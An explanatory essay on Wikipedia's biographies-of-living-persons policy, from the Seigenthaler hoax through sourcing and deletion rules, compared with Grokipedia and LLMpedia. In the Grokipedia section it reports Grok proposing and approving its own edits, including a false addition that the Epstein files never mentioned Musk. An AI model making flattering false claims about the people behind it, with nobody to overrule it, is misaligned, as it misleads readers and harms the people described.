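# Wikipedia's rules on biographies of living people, and whether AI-written encyclopedias can match them

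## How Wikipedia and a machine-written encyclopedia produce an article

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written and revised since 2001. Its English edition had just over seven million articles in September 2025, many of them about living people. Its editors apply stricter rules to statements about living people than to other content, and they have special powers to remove and hide such statements. Since October 2025 Wikipedia has had a rival, Grokipedia, where a language model (an AI system trained to predict text, which lets it write) drafts the articles and decides whether to accept proposed corrections.

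### One change to a Wikipedia article

Suppose a reader notices that a Wikipedia article gives the wrong founding year for a company. She clicks "edit", changes 1998 to 1996, cites a newspaper article, adds a short note describing the change and publishes it. On most pages, the new text appears at once, without prior approval. The revision history, which is public, keeps every version of the page, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the earlier one. Editors call this a revert, and the history records it too. Volunteers make around a quarter of a million edits a day, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*.

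*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) reports that bots made 2–4% of edits on English Wikipedia in 2006 and about 16% by 2009. Most of these bots undo vandalism, enforce formatting or repair links, following rules that people wrote. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both use automation, but they differ in who writes the claims and who chooses the sources for them.

If a second editor believes that the founding year of 1998 was right and reverts the change, by custom both editors go to the talk page, a public discussion page attached to the article. There they look for consensus, which Wikipedia judges by the quality of the arguments rather than the number of people on each side. If they get stuck, they can invite outsiders to comment, and an editor with no stake in the dispute then reads the discussion and writes up the outcome.

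Rank matters little in these arguments. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales objected on the talk page of the article "Gaza genocide" that its framing was not neutral, and proposed a different one. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, quotes one reply: "Show your homework and argue your position." Wales has no special editorial privileges, and the editors he was addressing had already spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence.

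When discussion fails to settle a dispute, an administrator, a volunteer chosen by other editors, can lock the page or block an account, such as that of someone who keeps reverting changes instead of discussing them. Administrators can also delete pages, but they have no extra say over what an article should contain. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, hears the hardest disputes about conduct. It can ban editors and remove administrators from their role, but it also leaves the wording of articles to the editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site and answers for it in court, does not normally write or edit articles.

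Most talk-page arguments turn on policy. A policy on Wikipedia is a rule with wide acceptance among editors that everyone should normally follow, while a guideline is a set of best practices that leaves room for occasional exceptions. Three core content policies apply to every article:

- **Neutrality:** editors must represent fairly, and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a subject.
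- **Verifiability:** it must be possible to trace what an article contains to a reliable source, meaning a published one with a reputation for checking facts.
- **No original research:** editors may not add their own unpublished analysis, or combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

The policies apply even to editors who are right. An editor who knows the founding year because she worked at the company cannot justify including it until she finds it in a published source. The policies do not require a citation for every statement, though. Wikipedia's no original research policy gives the example "Paris is the capital of France", which needs no citation because nobody is likely to object to it and everyone knows that sources exist.

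These processes start only when somebody notices a problem. A false sentence on a page nobody watches can stay there, as a hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler did for four months in 2005.

### The same change on Grokipedia

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026 the site's landing page gave a figure of over six million, as DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report. The drafting is the work of Grok, xAI's family of language models. Musk described the procedure at a conference in September 2025, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported: Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page, works out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites the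 page accordingly. Outsiders have little more to go on. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, note that xAI has disclosed no methodology.

A reader who wants to correct the founding year in a Grokipedia article must log in, highlight the passage and fill in a form, because she cannot edit the text directly. Her suggestion joins a queue with the label "in review", which changes to "approved" or "rejected" and, if the edit is made, to "implemented". Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. Grok decides on each suggestion and, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026), also generates an explanation. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that the median response time in the first months was about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson found that Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of factual corrections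 before late April 2026, when the whole process stopped for about five months.

Grok both proposes changes and judges them. Its automated accounts submitted 57.8% of the edit requests that DiResta and Robertson collected, and they had overtaken human readers by around January 2026. Columbia Journalism Review described a mistaken proposal from that month. A day after the release of a batch of files concerning Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. A Wikipedia editor can make the same mistake, but other editors can then remove it, whereas on Grokipedia only Grok judges its own proposals.

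Some people have still put a lot of work into Grokipedia. Thirteen contributors account for 42.6% of the human requests, and the most active of them submitted more than 8,000 corrections across 4,000 pages. Which pages people edit may matter as much as how many people edit. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each site in the weeks after Grokipedia began to take suggestions. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on pages in the news, such as those of politicians who had just died or taken office, while Grokipedia's contributors preferred subjects of lasting interest, such as Musk's companies, Adolf Hitler and climate change. The difference is relevant to biographies because they are most likely to attract both readers and errors when their subjects are in the news. However, the comparison covers only the first weeks of suggestions on Grokipedia, and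 the pattern may not have lasted.

Grokipedia's log also differs from a revision history. It lists requests and verdicts, but it doesn't let readers see earlier versions of an article. DiResta and Robertson had to compare snapshots of about 480 pages in the Wayback Machine, an independent web archive, to find out whether the text of articles was still changing. Their evidence suggests that a mass rewrite took place on 14 March 2026. On Wikipedia, a rewrite like that would be recorded in the history of every page it changed.

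### How much of Grokipedia is Wikipedia

Grokipedia adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia. Musk said a few days after the launch that the team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, between 28 and 30 October 2025 and compared them with Wikipedia as it stood on 28 October. They found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried the footer "The content is adapted from Wikipedia". Wikipedia's licence requires this credit. It lets anyone copy and alter the text, even for profit, if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms.

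Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), turned each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how closely the chunks from the two sites matched. Articles with the footer were about 90% similar to their originals, and those without it were 77% similar. These scores measure similarity of meaning, not the share of identical words. Some pages are plain copies, including some without the footer. The entry on an Indian power station repeats Wikipedia's text, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". The 56% is therefore best read as a minimum for how much of the site, at launch, came from Wikipedia.

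When Grok copies a Wikipedia biography of a living person, the copy omits claims that Wikipedia's editors rejected and keeps the sources they accepted, so Grokipedia inherits some of Wikipedia's protection for the people it describes. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, however, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, with a bias towards biographies, politics, society and history. Entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament also differed more from their originals than other pages did. Hadad and colleagues used a statistical model of which pages Grok rewrote and found that the strongest predictor was the number of references on the Wikipedia page. Recent reverts also raised the odds of a rewrite, while heavily read pages were more likely to be copied unchanged, other things being equal. Grok therefore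 tended to rewrite the pages that Wikipedia's editors had documented most thoroughly and disputed most recently.

These figures describe the site at its launch, when it had under a million articles, and before the rewrite of March 2026. The share has probably fallen since. Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who collected their articles in September 2026, judge that recent versions rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. They also cite an analysis by Mohammadi and Yasseri, which found that Grok had substantially rewritten about two thirds of the articles compared. If the trend continues, Grokipedia will increasingly need safeguards for living people that don't come from Wikipedia.

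### Why its errors travel

Relatively few people read Grokipedia directly. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, which placed it 11,022nd among the world's websites. Its content reaches many others through AI assistants, which search the web and answer in their own words. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that makes search-tracking tools, which counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million.

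Grokipedia is a minor source compared with Wikipedia, but a single answer from an AI assistant can still put a false claim from a Grokipedia biography in front of the subject's employer or neighbour. The person who asked sees a fluent sentence, perhaps with a link, and has no particular reason to open the page and study its log. Correcting the Grokipedia article does not change the answers that assistants have already given.

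### Machine-written encyclopedias that publish their methods

The makers of Grokipedia, the largest machine-written encyclopedia, chose to keep its workings secret. Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski, at TU Dresden in Germany, have built another, LLMpedia, and released every prompt, article and verdict. It contains about 1.3 million articles by three model families, about a million of them by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models wrote from memory, without access to Wikipedia or the web. Each run in the main collection began with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model outlined and wrote the article, then marked the terms that deserved articles of their own. A filter removed duplicates and generic words such as "engineer", the remaining terms joined the queue, and the process repeated.

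Saeed and Razniewski then checked a sample of the claims. A second model broke each sampled article into at most ten claims and marked each one as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. It gathered the evidence by searching only for the subject's name, so that the article could not influence the results. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, checked against Wikipedia, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% lacked sufficient evidence. Such a low rate of refuted claims may be good enough for a study of models' factual knowledge, but under Wikipedia's verifiability policy an editor could challenge nearly a third of the claims.

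The share of unsettled claims also grows as subjects become more obscure. *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the public site (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), reports that 94% of claims had support in articles one link away from the starting subject. In articles six links away, where Wikipedia covered only about half of the subjects, 56% did. The sample mixes people with subjects of other kinds, such as places and institutions, so it gives no error rate for biographies, but claims about little-known people are likely to have less support.

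LLMpedia is not presented as a reference work. The site carries a warning that any article may contain fabrications, and its makers say they do not intend it for profiling individuals. Each article is generated in a single pass, and nobody revises it. By contrast, STORM, a research system that Shao and colleagues published in 2024, gathers material from the web before it writes, but on the scale of hundreds of articles. The makers of machine-written articles can evidently be open about their methods, but this openness does not by itself give the people described anyone to complain to.

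Wikipedia's editors have built up safeguards for living people. The question is whether an encyclopedia written by a language model has these safeguards, or could have them. If it lacks them, a second question is whether machine writing must always lack accountable editorial judgement or has only lacked it so far. Editorial judgement is accountable when the person who decides what to publish must give reasons and can be overruled and sanctioned.

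## Why living people have a rule of their own

### The biography of John Seigenthaler

On 26 May 2005 someone without an account created a Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, a retired journalist from Nashville, Tennessee. One of its few sentences correctly said that he had been an assistant to Attorney General Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. The rest falsely claimed that people had briefly thought he was involved in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy, though "nothing was ever proven", that he had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984, and that he had then founded a large public relations firm.

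Three days later another user corrected the spelling of "early". Nobody changed the page again until 23 September, when one of Seigenthaler's colleagues replaced the text with his official biography after a friend had told Seigenthaler about the article. The Signpost (2005), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write about the project, found that very few other articles had linked to the page. Nobody knows how many people read it, because Wikipedia regularly deleted the logs that would have shown this.

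Seigenthaler then contacted Jimmy Wales, who asked an administrator to delete the old versions so that the false text would also disappear from the public history. In *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, his USA Today column of 29 November, Seigenthaler (2005) counted 132 days from the first version to 5 October, when he believed Wales had erased it. The false text was the live article for 120 of those days. The Signpost dates the deletion to 7 October. Reference.com and Answers.com, which copied Wikipedia automatically, kept showing the false text for about three weeks after the deletion.

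Wales had recently said in a television interview that Wikipedia's volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes. Seigenthaler answered in the column that only one volunteer had edited his biography in four months, to fix a typing error. Seigenthaler could not find out who had written it, because the author's internet provider would not name its customer without a subpoena and he decided not to sue. Daniel Brandt, an activist who was unhappy with his own Wikipedia article, supplied the technical information that led to a Nashville delivery company. Brian Chase, a manager there, had written the biography as a joke to shock a colleague. The Signpost (2005) reported that Chase apologised to Seigenthaler in person.

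Wikipedia's first response was to stop people without accounts from creating articles on the English edition, an experiment Wales began on 5 December 2005. He expected it to cut new pages from several thousand a day to about 1,500, which would give the volunteers who check them a better chance of keeping up, but he conceded that a hoaxer could still register an account. Seigenthaler accepted that the marketplace of ideas would take care of the problem in the end, but asked, "In the meantime, what happens to people like me?", as quoted in Newswatch's *Editor forces Wikipedia to clean up its act* (2005). The restriction was still in place a year later, when Wales wrote that it "did not achieve the intended effect", according to The Signpost's *The Seigenthaler incident* (2006).

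Seigenthaler also phoned Larry Sanger, who had founded Wikipedia with Wales but had held no authority there for three and a half years. In *WikiCritic comment*, Sanger recalls that Seigenthaler was angry less about the insult to himself than about how irresponsibly the system had been set up. Sanger agreed, and came to feel personally responsible for inflicting on the world what he later called an "engine of defamation". He wrote this account from memory, long afterwards, and says he is vague on some of the details. He objects that the design let a stranger publish a damaging claim about a named person to a huge audience without anyone's approval. One hoax among nearly a million articles is weak evidence of how often that happened, and Sanger gives no figures. But the hoax does show that the standard defence of open editing, that someone will soon fix any error, can fail on a page few people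 visit.

### Where the policy came from

The lasting response was a written rule, a page of guidance on biographies of living people that editors created in December 2005. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2006) quotes "the Daniel Brandt situation" as the reason, although the timing suggests that the hoax was the cause. Editors then cited the page increasingly often as the Seigenthaler affair made them nervous about articles on living people. In July 2006, after a short discussion, they raised it from a guideline to a policy.

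The rule therefore grew out of two different complaints. Seigenthaler's biography was false, and a correct one met the immediate need. Brandt objected to having an article at all, which fact-checking could not resolve.

### What the policy adds to the ordinary rules

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to follow the three core content policies and adds two requirements. Editors must always consider possible harm to a living subject when exercising editorial judgement. They must also keep a biography fair "at all times", so they cannot leave it one-sided on the assumption that somebody will improve it later.

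The second demand rules out eventualism, the Wikipedia editors' name for the view that every article is a work in progress, so a temporary lack of balance does no real damage. This is reasonable for an article about a medieval battle, where an error that stands for four months misleads some readers and a correction then puts the article right for everyone afterwards. An error about a living person does its damage during those four months, when an employer or a neighbour looks the person up, and the correction may never reach the people who read the false version. Seigenthaler compared this damage to feathers from a torn pillow, which nobody can put back. Volunteers correct most errors quickly, but that doesn't help him, since the errors that last longest tend to be on pages that nobody watches.

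The policy applies to any statement about a living person anywhere on Wikipedia, including talk pages, drafts, image captions, categories and the notes that editors attach to their changes. Editors may claim what they like about themselves on their own user pages, though, as long as they don't impersonate anyone. Anyone born within the past 115 years counts as living unless a reliable source has confirmed the death. Because an article can still hurt people after its subject has died, editors can extend the protection for up to two years after a death, particularly when contentious material affects living relatives, as in a possible suicide.

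Wikipedia requires every article to be accurate, so a false claim about a living person already breaks the ordinary rules. The living-persons policy goes further by also restricting statements that may well be accurate. Editors leave out home addresses and telephone numbers. They do not use trial transcripts or other court records to support claims about a living person, even if the documents are authentic. They remove poorly sourced praise as well as poorly sourced criticism.

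Libel law lets people sue after publication if a false statement has damaged their reputation. Wikipedia's editors must obey United States law, but their own policy applies before anybody complains, covers true and flattering statements too, and is enforced by removing text and blocking accounts instead of awarding damages. Libel law was of little use to Seigenthaler, because he would have had to sue an unknown person to learn that person's name, and a federal statute shielded the website.

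The policy also does not give people a right to approve their own biographies, though some editors have wanted something close to that. In June 2007 an editor called Durova nominated the article about Brandt for deletion, arguing that when good people disagree about an ethical decision, the people who must live with the consequences should make it. The Signpost's *Wikipedia critic's article merged* (2007) reported that this was the article's 14th deletion debate and that editors merged the material into related articles. Durova's principle did not become the general rule. If several reliable sources document a relevant allegation about a public figure, it belongs in the article even when the subject "dislikes all mention of it", though editors must report any denial. The subject's wishes carry weight in smaller matters. For instance, if someone complains that an article gives their full date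 of birth, editors should list only the year.

### "Do no harm"

Much of the argument in these years was about what should happen when editors could not agree whether to delete an article. Ordinarily, the article stayed. According to The Signpost's *BLP deletion rules discussed amidst controversial AFD* (2008), the editor SlimVirgin had proposed several times, most recently in April 2008, that articles about living people should be deleted in such cases. By then the Arbitration Committee had moved some way in this direction.

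Its case took its name from an editor, Badlydrawnjeff, and concerned biographies that administrators had deleted under the living-persons policy and that others had then restored. The committee opened the case on 30 May 2007 and closed it on 2 July. Its decision, *Requests for arbitration/Badlydrawnjeff* (2007), records the vote on each principle:

| Principle | Vote |
|---|---|
| Articles can affect living people's lives, so editors must consider the legal and ethical implications of what they do | 11 to 0 |
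| Articles should respect the subject's basic human dignity, above all when the person is known mainly as a victim | 11 to 0 |
| When editors question material about a living person, the rule of thumb should be "do no harm" | 9 to 2 |
| An administrator may delete a biography if every version of it significantly violates the policy, and nobody may restore it without actual consensus | 9 to 1 |

The committee gave "do no harm" a narrow meaning in the next sentence. Material that somebody has questioned stays out until editors decide to include it, where previously it might have stayed in until they decided to remove it. Editors who want to include the material therefore have to win the argument. If ten editors split evenly over a paragraph about someone's divorce, the paragraph stays out. The principle is not a test of what an article may contain, so it does not determine how they should vote.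 Once they have agreed to include the paragraph, the principle does not keep it out.

Along with its ruling, the committee warned individual users. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2007) lists a caution to Badlydrawnjeff to follow "the letter and the spirit" of the policy, and cautions or admonishments to two other users, Violetriga and Night Gyr, to stop restoring content deleted under it.

Editors adopted "do no harm", at least for a time, and later took it out. An older copy of Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, made after the 2007 ruling, calls it "an important rule of thumb" for writing about living people. The May 2024 version has a weaker sentence in its place, about always considering the possibility of harm. Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, an advice page with no binding force, gives a simpler account, in which editors considered the idea while developing the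 policy and "ultimately rejected" it.

The essay's reason for the change is that doing no harm is incompatible with neutrality, which seems right. Reporting a minister's fraud conviction harms the minister, so an editor who took "do no harm" literally would have to leave it out, along with every other damaging fact. Biographies of living people would then contain only achievements, which would be unfair to readers and often to the people whom the subjects had wronged.

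Under the weaker wording, however, two conscientious editors can consider the same harm and reach opposite conclusions, because the policy does not fix how much weight harm should have. The 2007 rule on the burden of evidence survived in a firmer form, and the burden still rests with the editor who adds or restores the material.

### The Foundation's resolution of 2009

So far all of this applied only to the English edition. In April 2009 the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees approved a statement on living people, unanimously according to Michael Snow's announcement on the Foundation's mailing list. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Resolution* (2009) starts with the site's reach. Wikipedia's articles were among the top search results for almost any query, so a potential employer or an acquaintance looking somebody up might well land on one.

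The trustees thought volunteers dealt reasonably well with vandalism and overly promotional articles. They worried more about persistent editors who set out to smear someone, and about marginally well-known people, whose articles "tend to improve much more slowly over time, if at all". Four years after the hoax, the trustees were officially admitting that eventualism fails for people like Seigenthaler, whose page attracted hardly any attention until he complained about it in a national newspaper.

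They urged volunteers to do four things:

- make sure that every language edition describing living people has a policy calling for special attention to neutrality and verifiability in those articles;
- take human dignity and privacy into account when adding or removing information;
- investigate new technical ways to assess edits and to let readers report problems;
- treat anyone who complains about how an article describes them with "patience, kindness, and respect".

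No local policy may circumvent the resolution, but most of it is encouragement, and it does not settle any dispute about what an article should include. This fits the Foundation's usual distance from editorial decisions. The Signpost (2009) reported that in August 2009 the Foundation's volunteer coordinator, Cary Bass, was forming a task force on biographies of living people in response to the resolution.

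### A true fact that will hurt

The policy is harder to apply to a true, well-sourced fact that is certain to hurt the person it concerns than to a false claim, which nobody defends keeping.

The essay on avoiding harm uses an example from about 2008: whether to mention that Jenna Bush, a daughter of President George W. Bush, had once been arrested for underage drinking. Editors should ask whether mainstream sources have reported the arrest over an extended period, whether it is definite fact and not speculation, and whether it would take up a fair share of the article given everything else she is known for. They should include a fact if all three answers are yes, leave it out if all three are no, and discuss it if the answers are mixed. According to the essay, the arrest belongs in her biography but should not dominate it.

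Suppose the same newspapers had reported the same arrest, but of a woman known to the public only because a gunman wounded her. Under the living-persons policy, editors must not prolong a victim's ordeal, and when in doubt they should cut a biography like hers back to essentials, even if the details are well sourced. The arrest is unrelated to why she appears in the encyclopedia, so editors should leave it out. The essay treats the same information as entirely appropriate for a sitting politician.

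The fact, the sources and possibly the distress are the same in all three cases, but the person's public role differs. The possibility of harm therefore raises the amount of relevance and coverage a fact needs before editors may include it, but doesn't automatically exclude it. The increase is greatest for people who are least in public life.

A serious objection is that if wide coverage justifies including a painful fact, the test gives the least protection to the people whom the press has pursued hardest. The test also assumes that repeating a well-known fact adds little harm, but an encyclopedia article may still be near the top of the search results years after newspapers have stopped covering the story. The essay notes that Wikipedia's articles tend to be permanent. The reply is that an encyclopedia that omitted what every major newspaper had printed would mostly protect prominent people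 from their own records, which is convincing for a senator but less so for a senator's child.

### Machine-written encyclopedias

Golden, another reference site, has a similar rule. *Biographies of living persons are held to a higher standard* closely follows Wikipedia's approach. Contributors should consider possible harm to living people, and the burden of evidence is on whoever adds information. But this rule is for contributors, and a machine-written encyclopedia needs one that governs what its model publishes.

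Neither LLMpedia nor Grokipedia clearly has a separate rule for living people. The advice not to use LLMpedia for profiling individuals does not distinguish between the living and the dead. xAI keeps its methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Grok has been told to treat living people differently.

Part of such a rule would be easy to write. A model can look up a date of birth, apply the 115-year limit and follow stricter instructions for anyone within it. It could also ask the essay's three questions about each damaging fact, but it would need reliable information on why the person is known and how widely the press has covered the matter.

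Keeping biographies fair at all times is much harder for a site that publishes first and corrects on request. Grokipedia added around 17,000 articles a day in its first ten months, whereas in 2005 Wales wanted to cut Wikipedia's new articles to 1,500 a day so that people could check them. A model can read drafts much faster than volunteers can, but readers' corrections only help once somebody has noticed the error, and in 2026 Grok stopped handling them for longer than the false biography of Seigenthaler stayed up. xAI could avoid relying on these corrections by holding back each article on a living person until its claims had passed a check, though it would have to accept a smaller encyclopedia.

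## The burden of proof: poorly sourced claims go at once

Holding back an article until its claims pass a check helps only if someone has decided what to check. Wikipedia's editors check the source first. If a claim about a living person is contentious and no reliable source supports it, they remove it immediately and discuss it afterwards.

### What editors must remove

A claim is contentious if somebody has challenged it or is likely to. "She was born in Leeds" is normally uncontentious unless someone disputes it. "She left the firm after a row over expenses" is contentious even before anyone challenges it. So is "she is the best surgeon in the country", because Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy treats unsupported praise like unsupported criticism.

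On other subjects, an editor who doubts a sentence can leave it in place with the label "citation needed", which warns careful readers and invites somebody to find a source. In May 2006 Wales asked editors to remove suspicious statements that would be libellous if false and ask about them on the talk page, rather than label them.

The policy rules out several kinds of source that an editor might otherwise use:

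- **Tabloids:** editors should not add material that only tabloids have reported. If a claim is verifiable and worth including, the policy reasons, better publications will have covered it too.
- **Self-published texts:** editors may never cite a blog, a social media post or a self-published book for a claim about somebody other than its author. A journalist's blog on a newspaper's site can be acceptable if the newspaper has full editorial control over it.
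- **Court records and other public documents:** editors may use these only to add detail to what a reliable secondary source, such as a newspaper report on the case, has already discussed.

People can be sources on themselves only if their statements are not unduly self-serving and make no claims about others, and the article does not rest mainly on those statements.

### One claim, four sources

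Suppose Anna Reeve, an invented person, runs a small charity and has a Wikipedia article. Someone adds the sentence "Reeve was investigated for fraud in 2009". Whether that sentence can stay depends on its source.

| Source for the claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tabloid story and nothing else | Editors remove it | No better publication has reported it |
| A former colleague's blog | Editors remove it | Somebody other than Reeve published it without any editor |
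| A court filing from 2009 that names her | Editors remove it | The filing is a primary source, and no reliable secondary source has discussed it |
| Reports in two newspapers with good reputations | Editors decide whether to keep it | The sources are good enough, but Reeve has not been convicted |

Because Reeve is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that she committed a crime unless a court has convicted her. If she were a government minister and the investigation were relevant to her career, the newspaper reports would be enough to include it. The article would then describe the investigation without implying guilt, and would include any denial.

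The investigation may have happened in all four cases, so the rule sometimes removes a true sentence. An editor who finds a better source can usually restore it easily, but harm to Reeve from a false sentence is much harder to undo.

### Claims that only look sourced

An editor can also make an unsupported claim from good sources. Suppose one newspaper reported that police investigated Reeve's charity in 2009, and another that she was its treasurer that year. An editor might combine the two reports and write that police investigated Reeve. Wikipedia calls this synthesis. Neither newspaper reported that claim, and the police may have suspected a supplier. Under the living-persons policy, editors must remove a contentious synthesis at once, along with any contentious claim that rests on an editor's own interpretation of a source.

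Circular reporting is harder to spot. Suppose the sentence about Reeve stays in her article for a year without a source, and a magazine writer copies it into a profile of her. An editor then finds the profile and cites it. The claim now appears to have a respectable source, although the magazine got it from Wikipedia. An editor who suspects this can look in the revision history to see whether the sentence is older than the profile. Grokipedia doesn't give its readers a revision history to check.

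### Removing the claim a fourth time

Wikipedia's edit warring policy normally bars editors from undoing other people's work on the same page more than three times within 24 hours, even if they are right. Administrators commonly block first offenders for a day.

Removing contentious, poorly sourced material about a living person is exempt from the three-revert rule. If someone adds the tabloid story about Reeve four times in an afternoon, another editor may remove it four times, and only the person adding it risks a block. Administrators should not normally use their powers in a dispute they are part of, but they may lock a page or block an account to stop a clear violation of the living-persons policy, even if they have been editing the article themselves.

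An editor who wants to protect a politician's reputation could abuse this exemption by calling every criticism poorly sourced. The policies partly address this by requiring anyone who relies on the exemption to explain it where others can see. Both also warn that what counts as exempt can be controversial, and recommend taking doubtful cases to a noticeboard, a page where other editors can look at the dispute.

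An editor who wants to restore a removed claim must show that it complies with the content policies, and must also get consensus first if the claim hasn't changed significantly. The person who removed it does not have to prove that it was false.

### The deletions of January 2010

It was less clear what editors should do with a whole article that cited no sources. In January 2010 Wikipedia had about 50,000 such biographies of living people. An administrator called Rdm2376 began deleting those that nobody was watching and nobody had edited for at least six months. The false biography of Seigenthaler had stayed online in much the same conditions.

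The Signpost reported that some administrators joined in and others tried to stop them. Geni blocked Rdm2376, and Coffee lifted the block. DESiegel imposed another, then lifted it because the dispute had gone to the Arbitration Committee. Wales supported Scott MacDonald, who was deleting biographies that had lacked sources for at least three years. One opponent counted more than 500 deletions.

The committee received 76 statements and ruled without opening a full case. It called the deletions a reasonable use of administrators' discretion and commended the administrators who made them, but urged them to be "less chaotic" in future. It told the administrators who had interfered that enforcing the living-persons policy took precedence over "mere procedural concerns", and declared an amnesty for everyone. *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 6* (2010) records the ruling, which relied partly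 on the Badlydrawnjeff decision of 2007. That decision had placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to include disputed material.

The committee left the general question to a request for comment, an open consultation among editors. According to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Biographies of living people/Archive 2* (2010), 470 editors wrote more than 200,000 words in its first phase. Supporters of deletion argued that nobody was likely to find sources for articles that had lacked them for years, and that the threat of deletion would make people look. Anyone could write a deleted article again with sources.

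Opponents replied that the policy was aimed at contentious claims, and that most unsourced biographies contained none. In Wikipedia's request for comment on biographies of living people, an editor called Nsk92 added that the real disputes tended to be over articles that cited sources but whose subjects were still unhappy. Nsk92 also objected that a single administrator deleting an article on sight could easily make a mistake, whereas the normal procedures give others a chance to look at it.

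Both arguments had some merit. By early February editors had cut the number of unsourced biographies by more than 10%, which suggests that the pressure worked. But the closing summary of the first phase found broad agreement that unsourced articles were only a small part of the problem. They attracted attention partly because a category listed them, which made them easy to find, whereas finding a false claim with a respectable footnote means reading the source.

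The participants rejected a proposal to delete poorly referenced or unreferenced biographies on sight, by 157 to 55, and backed one that gave seven days' notice, by 163 to 35. The procedure that resulted now has its own page, Wikipedia's policy on proposed deletion of biographies of living people. It has four steps:

1. An editor checks that the biography contains no sources of any kind, including links, and tags it for deletion.
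2. Anyone who objects must add at least one reliable source that supports at least one statement about the person. Nobody may remove the tag until then.
3. After seven days, an administrator other than the one who added the tag looks for an earlier version worth restoring and, if there is none, may delete the article.
4. An administrator can bring the article back if somebody is prepared to add a reliable source.

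Editors cannot tag an article that contains even a useless link, but once an article is tagged, they need a reliable source to remove the tag. This means they don't have to argue about the quality of sources before tagging. According to the archived discussion *Proposed deletion of biographies of living people/Archive 4*, the procedure at first applied only to articles created after 18 March 2010. It therefore kept the backlog from growing but did not clear it. If an article cites a newspaper for somebody's job title, editors cannot use the procedure to delete it, even if the next sentence accuses the person of theft. They have to remove the accusation under the ordinary rule.

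### What Grokipedia cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of their verdicts on frequently discussed sources, which covers 880 websites. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare the citations on the two sites in October 2025.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
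| Articles citing at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for Grokipedia articles without a Wikipedia credit and their Wikipedia equivalents | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The gap was widest where Grok had rewritten the most. Among Grokipedia's entries on subjects that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 85.5% cited at least one generally unreliable source and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one, compared with 53% and 2.0% on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figures come from an earlier version of the analysis, quoted in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. For sitting members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia's entries tended to have a smaller share of high-quality citations and a larger share of low-quality ones, but they don't give the size of the difference.

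A comparison based on a list made by Wikipedia's own editors favors Wikipedia, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated it with ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled from several outside assessments of news sites. Sources that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's share was still higher, but the gap was smaller. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations on either site.

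Grokipedia's entries are more likely than Wikipedia's to include a bad source partly because they cite about twice as many sources, but this doesn't explain why bad sources make up a larger share of all its citations. Grokipedia's entries are also much longer, so they have only about 20 references per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 35, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable and cite fewer sources*.

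A poor source does little harm if it supports only the date of a concert, and the comparison doesn't separate such uses from accusations. One of the more serious uses is in Grokipedia's entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that falsely links Bill and Hillary Clinton to several deaths. The entry cites two articles from InfoWars, a conspiracy website, that question official findings. Wikipedia's living-persons policy would apply to this page even though it is not a biography.

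DiResta found a similar problem in her own entry. Grokipedia claimed that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, which she says is false. The claim came from Mike Benz, a former State Department employee, and the writer Michael Shellenberger had repeated it in written testimony to Congress. This made the claim look official, but Wikipedia's editors could not have relied on the testimony, because the policy bars using public documents to support assertions about living people.

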